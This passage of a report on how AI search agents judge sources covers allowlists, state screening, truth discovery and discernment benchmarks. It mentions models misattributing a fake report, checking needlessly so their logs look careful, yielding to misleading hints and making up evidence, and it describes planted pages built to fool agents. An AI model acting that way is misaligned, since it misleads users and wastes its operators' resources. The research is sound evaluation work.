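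The discussion site Reddit supplied an average of 3.83 per cent of the citations in ChatGPT's search answers from mid-July to 7 August 2026, according to the analytics company Promptwatch. A week later the figure was about 0.5 per cent. The decline began on the day ChatGPT changed how it splits up search queries, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the change caused it. Reddit has a licensing deal with OpenAI, reportedly worth $60 million to $70 million, so even a paid licence doesn't guarantee that an agent will read the source.

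A source can also go out of date without losing its place in the results. Klonick and DiResta report that Grokipedia, the AI-generated encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI, apparently stopped updating its articles in April 2026. Other AI systems nevertheless cited it an estimated 356,000 times. The county's agent could be relying on such a page, and a list of approved sources that included the domain in March would still include it.

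Their third case concerns training. In August 2026, Google won a bankruptcy auction with a $10 million bid for the internal records of Spirit Airlines, a failed American carrier. The sale, not yet final when they wrote, covered about 100 million emails. Healthy companies don't sell their emails, so a model may learn about business disproportionately from companies that failed.

Publishers add to the skew when they block AI crawlers, and reputable sites are more likely to do so. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, in *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), found that 60 per cent of reputable sites barred at least one AI crawler in robots.txt, compared with 9 per cent of misinformation sites. Blocking also varies by country. Richard Fletcher of the Reuters Institute found that, at the end of 2023, 79 per cent of the most popular news sites in the United States barred OpenAI's crawlers, compared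 with 20 per cent of those in Mexico and Poland.

Suppose a topic has 100 pages, split evenly between reputable and misinformation sites, and those blocking rates apply to the crawler that builds an agent's index. The agent could find about 20 reputable pages and 45 misinformation pages, so the reputable share would fall from 50 to 31 per cent before anyone had judged a page. The real effect is probably smaller, because a site that bars one crawler may admit others. It also depends on who labelled the sites as reputable.

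Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues in CyberScoop's *The quiet way AI normalizes foreign influence* that restricting chatbots' access to American newspapers already favours authoritarian states, whose outlets are free to read. The foundation tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on current international conflicts and found that 57 per cent of answers cited what it classed as state-aligned propaganda. It did not test what the chatbots would have cited if American newspapers had been open to them. The classification is also open to dispute. Siskind's leading example is Al Jazeera, which Qatar funds but Wikipedia's editors consider generally reliable, so an approver who used her labels would remove it, while one who used Wikipedia's would keep it.

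Publishers have good reason to restrict AI companies' access to their work, even if doing so makes AI less accurate. Reporting costs money, and an agent that summarises an article for free may take away a reader who would have paid for it. Licensing pays the publisher, but usually opens the archive to only one AI company at a time. The *New York Times*, which is suing OpenAI, licensed its journalism to Amazon in 2025. Two agents with the same allowlist may have access to different newspapers because their makers signed different contracts.

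AI companies can reply that every search system must rank sources and that publishing each adjustment would help spammers. Klonick and DiResta accept that each decision may be reasonable by itself. They add that newspapers and libraries were never neutral either, but that readers could at least see which institution had made the choice.

### State screening of training text

China has the most explicit rules on which sources a model may learn from. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers of public services to obtain training data lawfully and to uphold "core socialist values". A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has set out a procedure for this since November 2025. Developers must assess a sample from each source before collecting from it, and must reject the source if more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal or unhealthy" information.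 They must check again after collection, using the same limit. The standard is formally a recommendation, but companies must register public chatbots with the authorities, which gives them a strong reason to follow it.

Chinese rules on illegal online content cover obscenity and incitement to terrorism, which many countries restrict, but also subverting state power, harming the nation's honour and spreading rumours that disturb social order. An accurate report can still fall into one of the political categories. If officials regard residents' posts about brown tap water as rumours, a forum full of true reports could fail the assessment.

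Because the limit applies to the whole source, it removes much more than the banned material. Suppose a newspaper has published 1,000 articles, 60 of them on a banned subject. At 6 per cent it exceeds the limit, so the model also loses the other 940 articles, on football, floods and drinking water. A larger paper that ran the same 60 articles among 2,000 would pass at 3 per cent. The rule therefore tends to exclude specialists in sensitive subjects and admit general outlets that rarely cover them.

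Sampling makes developers even more cautious. If 4 per cent of a site's pages are forbidden and a developer checks 100 at random, there is about a 21 per cent chance that more than five will be forbidden and the site will fail. A developer who fears the regulator more than a gap in the data may avoid such sites.

Defenders of state screening can argue that every government bars some material, and that a public authority has more right than a private company to decide what to bar. The European Union, for example, has banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik from broadcasting since 2022. The Chinese standard also gives a threshold that developers can check, while OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the thresholds of their quality filters. But a published threshold doesn't help outsiders who can't safely dispute what counts as forbidden, whereas Wikipedia's editors can reopen the decision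 on the *Daily Mail* and NewsGuard can take the FTC to court.

The US federal government uses its buying power to influence AI tools. Siskind reports that White House guidance requires the AI tools that agencies buy to be "truthful" and "ideologically neutral". The guidance also covers transparency about how the tools cite sources. It doesn't list approved sources, so companies that want government contracts have to guess which ones officials will consider neutral.

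### Swapping the lists

An approver can measure how much a gatekeeper's choices matter by keeping the agent and the questions fixed and changing only the list. She would give the agent the same questions on a saved copy of the web with each of several lists:

- sites that score at least 60 with NewsGuard;
- sites with high credibility from MBFC;
- sites that Wikipedia's editors consider generally reliable;
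- sites chosen by people who think those three lists are biased against them;
- sites chosen by journalists or librarians in the region that the questions concern;
- sites drawn at random from the saved copy.

Agents sometimes answer the same question differently on two attempts, so she should run each list at least twice. The effect of swapping two lists is then

share of answers that differ between the lists − share that differ between repeat runs with one list

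Suppose 31 per cent of an agent's answers change when a tester replaces NewsGuard's list with a regional one, and 12 per cent change when the tester reruns the agent with either list unchanged. The swap itself accounts for about 19 percentage points. The tester should count refusals separately, because they show a gap in the list's coverage rather than a change in what the agent believes.

A large difference doesn't show which list is biased, so she also needs questions whose answers she can establish without any of the lists, such as a laboratory result or an election count. Random errors should point in both directions, so if 20 wrong answers about two rival parties are split evenly, the list is merely unreliable. If 18 of the 20 flatter the same party, the list is probably biased, since chance would produce a split that lopsided, in either direction, only about once in 2,500 tests. For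 questions without an agreed answer, such as whether a protest was justified, graders from opposing sides could judge each answer's slant without knowing which list produced it.

The choice of lists matters as much as the scoring. NewsGuard's and MBFC's ratings overlap, so replacing one with the other may change little even if both are wrong about the same outlets. The critics' and regional lists are meant to expose this kind of shared bias, and the questions need similar variety. For example, an agent may do equally well with every list on questions about Washington, but fail on questions about Nairobi with every list except the regional one.

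Changing the list of approved sources also doesn't affect what the model learned in training. If the developer filtered the training text with the same ratings, the agent may give the same slanted answer whatever it reads. This is less of a problem for questions about events after training, because the model has to rely more on its sources.

Once the administrator finds a difference, she can look for its cause by removing one source at a time and rerunning the affected questions. If removing a single local paper changes most of the answers about a district, her list depends on that paper's editor for its coverage of the district, and she needs to find a second source there.

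## Can an agent work out for itself which sources to trust?

Since every gatekeeper has biases, the county might prefer to let its agent judge sources for itself. The agent would then have to recognise a good source on a question it can't answer, which is an old problem. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender.

### A novice between two experts

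Ten years after his paper on epistemic paternalism, Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gave the problem its modern form. A novice hears two apparent experts contradict each other, and she has no opinion of her own on the subject that she trusts. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might help her choose between them:

- the arguments that each expert gives, including replies to the other;
- the agreement of other experts;
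- the judgment of people who assess experts, including through degrees and other credentials;
- the experts' interests and biases;
- the experts' track records.

The novice usually can't check an expert's premises, but she may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman accepts this as a sign of greater expertise, though he warns that quick, smooth replies may show only practice in debating. Someone writing a web page can easily appear to answer every objection, since no opponent is present. The false article in Shah and Ozgur's invented web, for instance, dismissed the correct figure in advance as coming from an abandoned draft.

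A source's interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a finding that 38 per cent of nonprofit-sponsored studies of new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. An agent that finds out who owns a review site can use the same kind of evidence. Such evidence helps less when a whole field shares a bias, because the experts a novice would ask about the bias have it too.

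Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, although it is not obvious how a novice could check an expert's past answers. His solution is that a novice can later check some answers that only an expert can give now. Today only a specialist can say whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see for themselves. An agent could do this on a large scale by comparing a review site's old claims about hundreds of filters with certificates that laboratories issued later. If the site was usually right, the agent has a reason to believe it about a filter that no laboratory has tested yet.

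### When a second opinion adds nothing

The agreement of other experts is the most tempting evidence for software, because counting is easy. Goldman shows when it is worthless. Suppose expert X believes a claim H. By Bayes's rule, learning this multiplies the novice's odds on H by

P(X believes H | H is true) / P(X believes H | H is false)

If she then learns that Y also believes H, she multiplies the odds again, by

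P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

If Y is a guru's disciple who believes whatever X believes, both probabilities are 1, so Y's agreement doesn't change the odds. The same is true if Y adopts X's opinions only 80 per cent of the time, whether they are true or false, because the ratio is then 0.8/0.8. Y's agreement is evidence only if Y would have been less likely to agree had X been wrong, perhaps because Y ran a separate test or checked X's reasoning for errors.

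This account of independence is more exact than "they don't copy each other", because Y can learn of the claim from X and still add evidence by checking it. It also explains why agreement among planted pages should not persuade an agent.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that deciding by how many experts agree is often a bad idea, but he argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. The argument certainly has a gap when the novice doesn't know how reliable the source being copied is. Suppose ten hospitals inspect several laboratories, all choose the same one, and then repeat its results without testing anything themselves. Their agreement on a particular result adds no new measurement, but their choice of laboratory is evidence that its measurements are good. The marketer's three pages provide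 no such evidence, because nobody chose carefully whom to copy.

### How much each source should count

If an agent does know how reliable its sources are, it can calculate how much weight to give each one. Take a yes-or-no question whose two answers start equally likely, and a source that is right with probability p whichever answer is true. A "yes" from this source multiplies the odds of yes by p/(1 − p), and a "no" divides them by the same amount. When the sources are independent, the agent multiplies all these factors together. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each source in effect casts a vote with the weight

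ln(p / (1 − p))

and the answer with the larger total is more likely to be true. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) credits Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush with showing in 1982 that this is the best possible rule when the reliabilities are known.

A source that is right 90 per cent of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 70 per cent of the time has a weight of 0.85. The better source therefore outweighs two of the weaker ones (1.69) but not three (2.54). When three weaker sources disagree with the better one, their answer has only about a 59 per cent chance of being true. If the three copied one another, they count as one source, and the better source's answer has a 79 per cent chance of being true. A source that is right half the time has a weight of zero, and one that is right 20 per cent of the time has a weight of −1.39, so its support counts against an answer.

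The number of sources that agree matters more when a question has many possible answers, because independent sources seldom make the same mistake. With ten equally likely answers and errors spread evenly among the wrong ones, a source's weight becomes ln(9p/(1 − p)). The better source then has a weight of 4.39 and each weaker one 3.04, so two weaker sources that agree outweigh it.

### Estimating reliability without an answer key

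An agent on the open web rarely knows p. Truth discovery is a family of methods that estimate the answers and the sources' reliability together. Li, Gao and colleagues (2015), in *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, describe the general procedure:

1. Give every source the same weight.
2. For each question, choose the answer with the most weight behind it.
3. Estimate each source's reliability from how often it gave the chosen answers, and adjust its weight.
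4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

They illustrate it with three sources that disagree about where six politicians were born:

| Politician | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Virginia | Virginia | Maryland |
| Lincoln | Illinois | Kentucky | Kentucky |
| Gandhi | Delhi | Porbandar | Mumbai |
| Kennedy | Texas | Massachusetts | Massachusetts |
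| Obama | Kenya | Hawaii | Kenya |
| Roosevelt | Georgia | New York | New York |

Source 2 is right every time. A majority vote gives Kenya as Obama's birthplace and gives no clear answer for Gandhi. On the five politicians other than Gandhi, Source 1 matches the majority twice, and Sources 2 and 3 each match it four times. Source 1 now appears to be wrong more often than right, so its support for Kenya counts against Kenya, and Hawaii wins although only Source 2 gave it. Li and colleagues present being able to find a true minority answer as a main advantage over voting.

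But the same step also replaces Virginia with Maryland as Washington's birthplace, because Source 1 supports Virginia. Sources 2 and 3 have the same pattern of agreement. They agree with each other three times, and Source 1 agrees with each of them once, so repeating the procedure cannot show which is better. But if the agent already knows one answer, that Washington was born in Virginia, Source 2 ranks above Source 3 and the procedure gets all six birthplaces right.

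Real collections have many more questions, which usually break such ties. But a source's reliability varies by subject, so some methods treat one website as several sources and rate each type of claim separately. Many sites also make only one or two claims, too few to estimate their reliability well. This is a serious limitation on the web, where a page about a new filter may be the first thing its author has published.

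### Copies and shared errors

An agent can count copies as one source only if it can detect them. Shared mistakes are much better evidence of copying than agreement alone, since good sources agree whenever they are right. Suppose two independent sources each get 10 per cent of questions wrong, and every question has nine equally likely wrong answers. They should make the same mistake on only about one question in 900. If they share five mistakes in 100 questions, one has almost certainly copied the other, or both have copied a third. Li and colleagues note that this test becomes ineffective when the copied source is good, because it has few mistakes to copy.

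The test also depends on knowing which answers are mistakes. Suppose an agent consults five sources on yes-or-no questions. Two are independent and right 90 per cent of the time. The other three are copies of one another and right 60 per cent of the time. The copies win every vote in the first round, so the procedure rates them 100 per cent reliable. Each good source agrees with them on 58 per cent of questions, so it is rated 58 per cent reliable. Later rounds produce the same ratings. The copies appear to share no mistakes, because the procedure has treated their wrong answers as correct.

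Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, observed this with 13 AI agents answering 160 multiple-choice exam questions. Six of the agents used the same weak model, Llama 3.2, and were right on 43 to 49 per cent of the questions. Four others used models from the Qwen2.5 family and were right on 76 to 83 per cent. A majority vote scored 62.4 per cent. Dawid–Skene, a classic method of estimating reliability from agreement, scored 50.0 per cent and rated the weak group most reliable. The same method beat majority voting on simulated agents that erred independently, so it failed here because the weak agents shared errors.

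Berti-Equille's remedy is to count each group of related agents as about one vote. Agents can be grouped by the model they use, or by how often they give the same answer, right or wrong. Neither method relies on a guess about the truth, which avoids circularity. Grouping by model raised the score to 71.6 per cent.

The same correction does harm when the largest group is the most accurate, because it discards good votes. Berti-Equille tried it on many smaller selections of the 13 agents. On the exam questions, it beat majority voting in 98 per cent of random selections whose largest group was not the most accurate, but lost in 84 per cent of those whose largest group was the most accurate. Neither of the two statistics tested could distinguish these cases without known answers.

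Known answers were more useful than any method of counting. Picking the agent that scored best on 20 marked questions gave 80.5 per cent accuracy, about nine points more than the correction achieved.

The county's agent could use the certification database to check what each review site claims about 20 certified or rejected filters before believing the site about a new one. This test would catch a careless site but might miss a dishonest one. Most truth-discovery methods assume that a source is equally likely to be right about everything, so a marketer can defeat them by describing 20 famous filters accurately and lying only about Brand X.

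### Retrieval that uses estimated reliability

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, built truth discovery into a search system. Before the system goes into use, a language model answers a set of test questions from each source separately. Software discards answers that the source's documents don't support and groups those that mean the same thing. The system then estimates each source's reliability by repeated weighted voting. When a user asks a question, the system checks sources from most to least reliable and stops once it has found four with relevant information.

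The researchers tested the system on simulated sources whose documents they had made true or false. With 1,000 sources available, it answered 76.8 per cent of questions correctly. Consulting all 1,000 raised this to 78.0 per cent but required over 100 times as much text. Using the four most reliable sources, regardless of whether they covered the question, gave only 68.9 per cent, so relevance mattered as well as reliability. The simulation modelled only each source's reliability and coverage, so the results don't show how the system would handle sources that copy one another.

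A test on real claims used two politicians and an account on X that posts breaking news. The system checked each claim against articles from Google News:

| Source | Claims | Actually true | Estimated true | Claims judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 388 | 16.5% | 17.5% | 94.9% |
| Politician B | 104 | 60.6% | 53.9% | 93.2% |
| Account on X | 244 | 73.8% | 66.0% | 79.5% |

The estimates are close, but the system had a lot of help. The politicians' claims came from PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, so journalists had already investigated every one, and the news results may have included their verdicts. The system did worst on recent posts, because less had been written about them. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that specialised topics are difficult for the same reason, and that a reliable account can suddenly start spreading falsehoods if someone hacks it.

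### Can a model read a track record?

A language model can also judge sources from their records, without a separate voting procedure. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) tested this by giving models the past answers of four other agents and having them identify the most reliable one. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, strong models such as DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly more than 85 per cent of the time. Two small Qwen models were right 40 to 52.5 per cent of the time, while random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

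An agent that knows which sources are reliable must still decide when to check them. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven models 324 scenarios in which a partner's work might be faulty. At each of three stages, a model had to choose an action, such as relying on the partner, paying for a test or taking over the work. The rules stated every probability and cost, so the researchers could calculate the best choice. GPT-5.6 Sol chose optimally at all three stages in 96.9 per cent of scenarios, while the other six models did so in 56.5 to 81.5 per cent.

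The most common fault in one part of the test was unnecessary checking. In 32 scenarios where paying for a check was a mistake, Claude Sonnet 5 paid in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Some of these checks could not have changed any later decision. An agent with this habit would look careful in its logs while wasting the county's money. The scenarios are also easier than the web, where nobody tells the agent how often a source is wrong or how much harm an error would do.

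### Training an agent to know where its evidence came from

Training might teach agents better habits than a prompt can. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SOAR*, used reinforcement learning to stop search agents from making up evidence when their searches return incomplete results. "Source-aware" in the method's full name means distinguishing the model's own memory from the text it retrieves, not one website from another.

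Ordinary training gives the same reward for a correct answer whether the agent read carefully or guessed from memory, so the agent learns to guess. SOAR distinguishes between these two ways of answering. Each time the agent writes a search query, the system retrieves three documents and also gives the same model the query alone, without the reasoning so far. The agent sees both results, labelled, and must declare which one its answer rests on. The largest part of the reward is for a correct answer, with smaller parts for following the required format and for giving an answer that matches the declared evidence.

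Huang and colleagues tested SOAR on seven sets of factual questions, using two small Qwen2.5 models and a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. With the smaller model, SOAR's average accuracy was 41.4 per cent, compared with 38.6 per cent for the best competing method. With the larger model, it was 44.8 per cent, compared with 42.5. SOAR had a much bigger effect on made-up evidence. The available information didn't support the reasoning in 16.1 per cent of cases with Search-R1, an earlier training method, but only 4.1 per cent with SOAR. Without the reward for matching the declared evidence, SOAR's rate was 6.8 per cent.

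This makes an agent's mistakes easier to trace, because a wrong answer comes with a statement of where it came from, but it doesn't teach the agent to doubt a page. An agent that reads the Brand X review, declares that it relied on retrieved text and repeats the claim about lead has satisfied the matching rule. Training would discourage this only through the reward for a correct answer, and only if the training data included false pages. When the researchers replaced the correct evidence with misleading text in 5 per cent of the training examples, SOAR's accuracy fell by 1.9 points and Search-R1's by 3.9. But that experiment measured how well training withstands some bad data, and the researchers leave malicious and conflicting web sources to future work.

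### Language models as raters of news outlets

An agent could also rate an outlet on first reading, without using its track record. Loru, Nudo and colleagues tested this in *Decoding AI Judgment* (2025) with three models that are now old: Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 405B. Each model read homepage text from 2,302 English-language news sites and labelled each site reliable or unreliable, without being given a definition of either word. The researchers compared the labels with NewsGuard's ratings.

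The models recognised 85 to 97 per cent of the sites that NewsGuard considers unreliable. They had more trouble with reliable sites. GPT-4o mini wrongly rejected 33 per cent of them, so an agent that used it to build its own allowlist would lose a third of its reliable sources. The models also agreed with Media Bias/Fact Check on more than 90 per cent of the outlets it rates high or low in credibility, but they disagreed among themselves about those in the middle, where an agent most needs help.

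Among sites that NewsGuard considers reliable, all three models labelled right-leaning ones unreliable substantially more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. This measures the models' political lean relative to NewsGuard's, so it can't show which is nearer the truth. But replacing NewsGuard with one of these models would not answer the complaint that raters treat conservative outlets unfairly, and would probably strengthen that complaint.

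The models' explanations suggest how they judged the sites. They associated reliable sites with terms such as "neutral tone" and "factual reporting", and unreliable ones with "sensationalism" and "conspiracy theories". These are reasonable clues, but most of them concern style, so Goldman's warning about smooth debaters applies. A marketer who writes calmly about laboratory methods will sound reliable, while the only accurate report on the county's pipes may be in a local paper with sensational headlines.

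### What a developer tells its model

Developers can also give a model written guidance on how to treat weak sources. Anthropic's main document of this kind calls for its model, Claude, to show "appropriate skepticism toward content from low-quality or unreliable websites". The Media Research Center (2026), a conservative American media-monitoring group, objects that the document does little to explain how Claude identifies such websites. The objection is fair, since recognising an unreliable site is the hard part.

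The vagueness is partly deliberate. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith explain that Anthropic generally prefers cultivating good judgment to imposing strict rules, because rules fail in situations nobody foresaw. They concede that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and make a model harder to manipulate. Those advantages matter a good deal when someone has written a page to manipulate the model.

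NewsGuard describes a case in which Claude told a tester that the French magazine *Le Point* had reported that 20,000 Ukrainian soldiers were in France illegally. The magazine had published no such report. The claim came from a fake video bearing its logo. Claude cited a page from the Pravda network and apparently never searched *Le Point*'s own website. A simple rule to search a publication's site before attributing a report to it would have been enough. Following that rule takes one search and doesn't require the knowledge of Russian propaganda needed to judge the Pravda page's reliability.

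## How can one test whether an agent trusts sources to the right degree?

NewsGuard could catch Claude's mistake about *Le Point* because it already knew that the magazine had published no such report. Misplaced trust is hard to detect when the tester doesn't know the right answer in advance. An agent may cite a good page but believe a bad one, or give the right answer only because it ignored everything it read. A tester needs to know how reliable each source is and to measure how much each one influences the agent.

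*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek et al., 2026) presents a test of this kind, called Learn2Discern, and reports nearly 670,000 trials on 13 models.

### One question, asked twice

In each trial, a model answers a numerical question. It then reads that a named news site gives a certain figure, followed by "What do you think now?", and answers again. The 4,248 questions include trivia, real search queries, World Bank statistics and results from old American opinion surveys, such as the percentage of people who thought of God as a judge in 1973.

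The researchers made each site's figure by multiplying the true answer by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3. They used 132 real news sites and took the sites' reliability from the combined ratings that Lin and colleagues built. They chose 22 sites for each combination of high or low reliability with high, medium or low popularity, so an agent in this test can infer little about a site's reliability from its popularity.

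Two quantities describe each trial:

update = |first answer − new answer|

improvement = |first answer − truth| − |claim − truth|

Suppose a filter cartridge lasts 60 days. The model first answers 40, reads a claim of 120 on a website, and changes its answer to 50. The update is 10. The improvement is 20 − 60 = −40, because the claim is 40 days further from the truth than the first answer. The model's own error still shrank from 20 days to 10, because its first answer was too low and it moved only slightly towards a claim that was too high. Improvement doesn't reflect this because it is calculated from the claim rather than the new answer.

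From these quantities, Ashkinaze and colleagues calculate three scores:

- Source discernment is the rank correlation between the size of the update and the site's reliability. It would be 1 if a more reliable site always produced a larger update, and 0 if reliability made no difference.
- Truth discernment is the rank correlation between the size of the update and the improvement.
- Correct defence is how often a model keeps a correct first answer after reading a false claim.

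| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Correct defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.03 | 0.16 | 56% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.03 | 0.13 | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.04 | 0.09 | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 83% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.03 | 0.05 | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.04 | 0.05 | 75% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.03 | 0.00 | 66% |
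| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.02 | −0.01 | 54% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.03 | −0.04 | 58% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.04 | −0.07 | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.03 | −0.25 | 53% |

No model's source discernment exceeded 0.06. Another test compared pairs of sites that gave the same figure for the same question. Models shifted their answers further for the more reliable site 51 or 52 per cent of the time, with ties counted as half. A site's popularity had about twice as much influence as its reliability (correlations of 0.07 and 0.03), though both effects are tiny. Judging by the margins of error, these scores pool the plain prompt with four prompts meant to help, so models may do slightly worse with the plain prompt alone.

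Newer models were better at recognising true claims but not at recognising good sources. The newer model had higher truth discernment and correct defence in all four pairs of older and newer models. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, truth discernment rose from 0.08 to 0.22, while source discernment fell from 0.06 to 0.03. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that better reasoning helps a model check a claim against its existing knowledge, but judging a site requires knowledge of that site, which training may not supply.

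### What the scores can hide

Zero is a misleading benchmark for truth discernment. Suppose a model's first answer is 60, which is correct, and it moves halfway towards any claim it reads. A claim of 120 moves it by 30 and a claim of 180 moves it by 60, so the worse claim gets the larger update. A model that trusts every claim equally will therefore tend to score below zero when its first answers are good. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which gave up nearly half its correct answers, may have behaved like this. By the same reasoning, a score slightly above zero can understate how well a model distinguishes better claims from worse ones.

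Correct defence can penalise good reasoning. Suppose an agent is 60 per cent sure of its answer to a yes-or-no question, and a source that is right 95 per cent of the time contradicts it. The agent should switch, but if its first answer happened to be correct, it loses a point for doing so. The measure would also give a score of 100 per cent to an agent that never changed its answers.

The researchers also attributed false figures to good and bad sites alike, so they could measure the influence of a site's reliability separately from that of a claim's truth. As a result, a model gained no accuracy in this test by trusting the better sites. Source discernment measures whether a model acts as if reputation mattered. It does not measure how much reputation should matter when a news site reports the number of teachers in Angola.

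The models also handled claims best on the kinds of question they already answered well. Across 65 pairings of a model with a set of questions, the correlation between accuracy beforehand and the quality of updates was 0.58. This is a problem for an agent that searches because it doesn't know the answer, since it would tend to handle claims less well on the kinds of question it needs to search for.

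### Misjudging a site, or ignoring one's own judgment

A model could have low source discernment because it doesn't know which sites are good, or because it doesn't act on what it knows. To tell these apart, the researchers used a prompt that required models to rate the site's reliability from 0 to 1 before answering again. The models' ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.41, so the models had a rough idea of which sites were better. Source discernment under this prompt was 0.089, but it rose to 0.46 when the researchers recalculated it using the models' own ratings.

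Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that both faults are substantial, since 0.46 is far below 1. This somewhat overstates the second fault, because even an ideal reasoner would score below 1. The size of an update also depends on how far the claim is from the first answer, and a model that is sure of a correct answer shouldn't change it much, whichever site it reads. The distinction between the two faults still matters to the county, because a table of reliability scores would help an agent that misjudges sites but not one that ignores its own judgment.

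The other prompts brought mixed results. Step-by-step reasoning improved two of the measures related to truth. Asking a model to consider whether its first answer was correct improved correct defence. Describing the task as Bayesian updating, with more weight for more reliable sites, raised source discernment but made models change their answers too readily, including correct ones. The prompt that required a rating is easy to add and worth including, but its score of 0.089 is still close to indifference.

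A survey of 299 American chatbot users supports the choice of measures. Respondents rated their agreement with the principle behind each measure from 1 to 9, and the averages were 8.1 for source discernment, 7.9 for truth discernment and 7.6 for correct defence. The first average comes from only 144 people, because the researchers had to correct an example and repeat the survey. Most respondents also said they would trust and use a chatbot less if it broke these principles. But few people would reject the idea that a chatbot should change its answer more when the change brings it closer to the truth. A chatbot can't follow that principle directly, since it would need to know the truth already.

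Learn2Discern gives models only a site's name and a number, without a search engine or full pages. To check whether models were merely discounting hearsay from the user, the researchers ran 8,000 more trials in which they told GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini that the model had searched the web itself and either confirmed the site's statement or found it in a snippet. Source discernment stayed near zero, so discounting hearsay doesn't explain the result. But an agent reading a whole page has much more information to use, such as the page's author, evidence and links. The test also includes no model newer than GPT-5.

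### How a model can have firm preferences and still fail

These results are compatible with the finding of Schuster and colleagues that models prefer government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to social media users, because the two experiments measured different things. A model can identify a source's type from a phrase such as "civil registry", but a careful regional paper and a careless one are both news sites. A model can therefore rank the types consistently and still be unable to tell two papers apart.

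Schuster and colleagues also used a different task, with invented facts for which the models had no prior answer. In Learn2Discern, one site contradicts the model's own answer, and a slight preference for that site may not be enough to change the number the model gives.

A stable preference may also not follow reliability. If a model always gave more weight to the more famous site, its ranking would never change, but its source discernment in Learn2Discern would be about zero, because good and bad sites there are equally famous. Both studies found signs of this habit. Schuster and colleagues' models, for example, favoured newspapers with larger circulations. The habit would do less harm on the real web, where fame and quality may go together, except to reliable sites that few people visit.

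### When the model knows the source's record

Later experiments told models how accurate a source was, which removes the need to recognise it. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, gave multiple-choice questions with four options to two small models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, and added a hint from a predictor with a stated accuracy r. If the predictor's errors fall evenly on the other three options, Bayes's rule multiplies the odds on the hinted answer by

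3r / (1 − r)

This factor is 1 when r is 25 per cent, because a predictor with that accuracy is only guessing. Raising r from 5 to 95 per cent should multiply the odds by 361. On average, it multiplied them by about 4.3 for Qwen and 1.5 for Gemma. Both models also moved towards the hint when the stated accuracy was zero, although an answer given by a predictor that is always wrong should be ruled out. They moved slightly towards hints from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", and much further towards the opinion of the user's dog.

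Larger models do better when they are shown a source's record. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) showed a log of 20 weekly forecasts of a river's level from each of two villagers to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. One villager had been right 18 times and the other 10 times. All six models put more confidence in the better forecaster's new forecasts, by 15.5 to 41.1 points out of 100.

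If someone starts with no opinion about a source and then sees it make k correct claims out of n, a standard estimate of its accuracy is (k + 1)/(n + 2). This gives 86 per cent for the better villager and 50 per cent for the other, a gap of 36 points if a rise and a fall are equally likely beforehand. By that standard, Llama 3.3 70B, which had the smallest gap, gave too little weight to the record, and Qwen3.5 27B, which had the largest, gave it slightly too much.

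Trust also depended on the subject. Five of the six models extended their trust from river levels to natural explanations of other events, such as goat pens causing a fever, but hardly at all to explanations involving spirits. Guan never specifies the true causes, so the experiment can't show how far the models should have extended their trust, but it does show that a single trust score for a source may hide large differences between topics.

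The newest models at least distinguish a fact from a rumour. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave models new information either as something they had learned or as something "someone said". In 13 of 15 set-ups, including ones with GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the rumour changed the models' stated probabilities by 2.0 to 8.9 percentage points less than the fact did. This shows that the models react to the source, but not that they trust it to the right degree, because nobody knows how much less weight a claim from an unnamed "someone" should get.

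### Grading the pages that agents cite

Another way to test complete products is to examine their citations. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave ten models with web search 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They graded 761,495 citations on whether the page supported the sentence that cited it, whether that type of page suited the subject (a personal blog might do for cooking but not for medicine), and whether the page's purpose suited the question. Pages seldom failed the third criterion.

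The cited page was unsuitable in 27.1 per cent of cases, and the answer misrepresented it in 30.6 per cent. Models that did well on one measure often did badly on the other. GPT-5 chose unsuitable pages only 8.0 per cent of the time but misrepresented 42.3 per cent of the pages it cited. Claude Haiku chose unsuitable pages 30.1 per cent of the time but misrepresented only 12.3 per cent. Most of the variation was between companies rather than between models from the same company, which suggests that the search system matters more than the language model.

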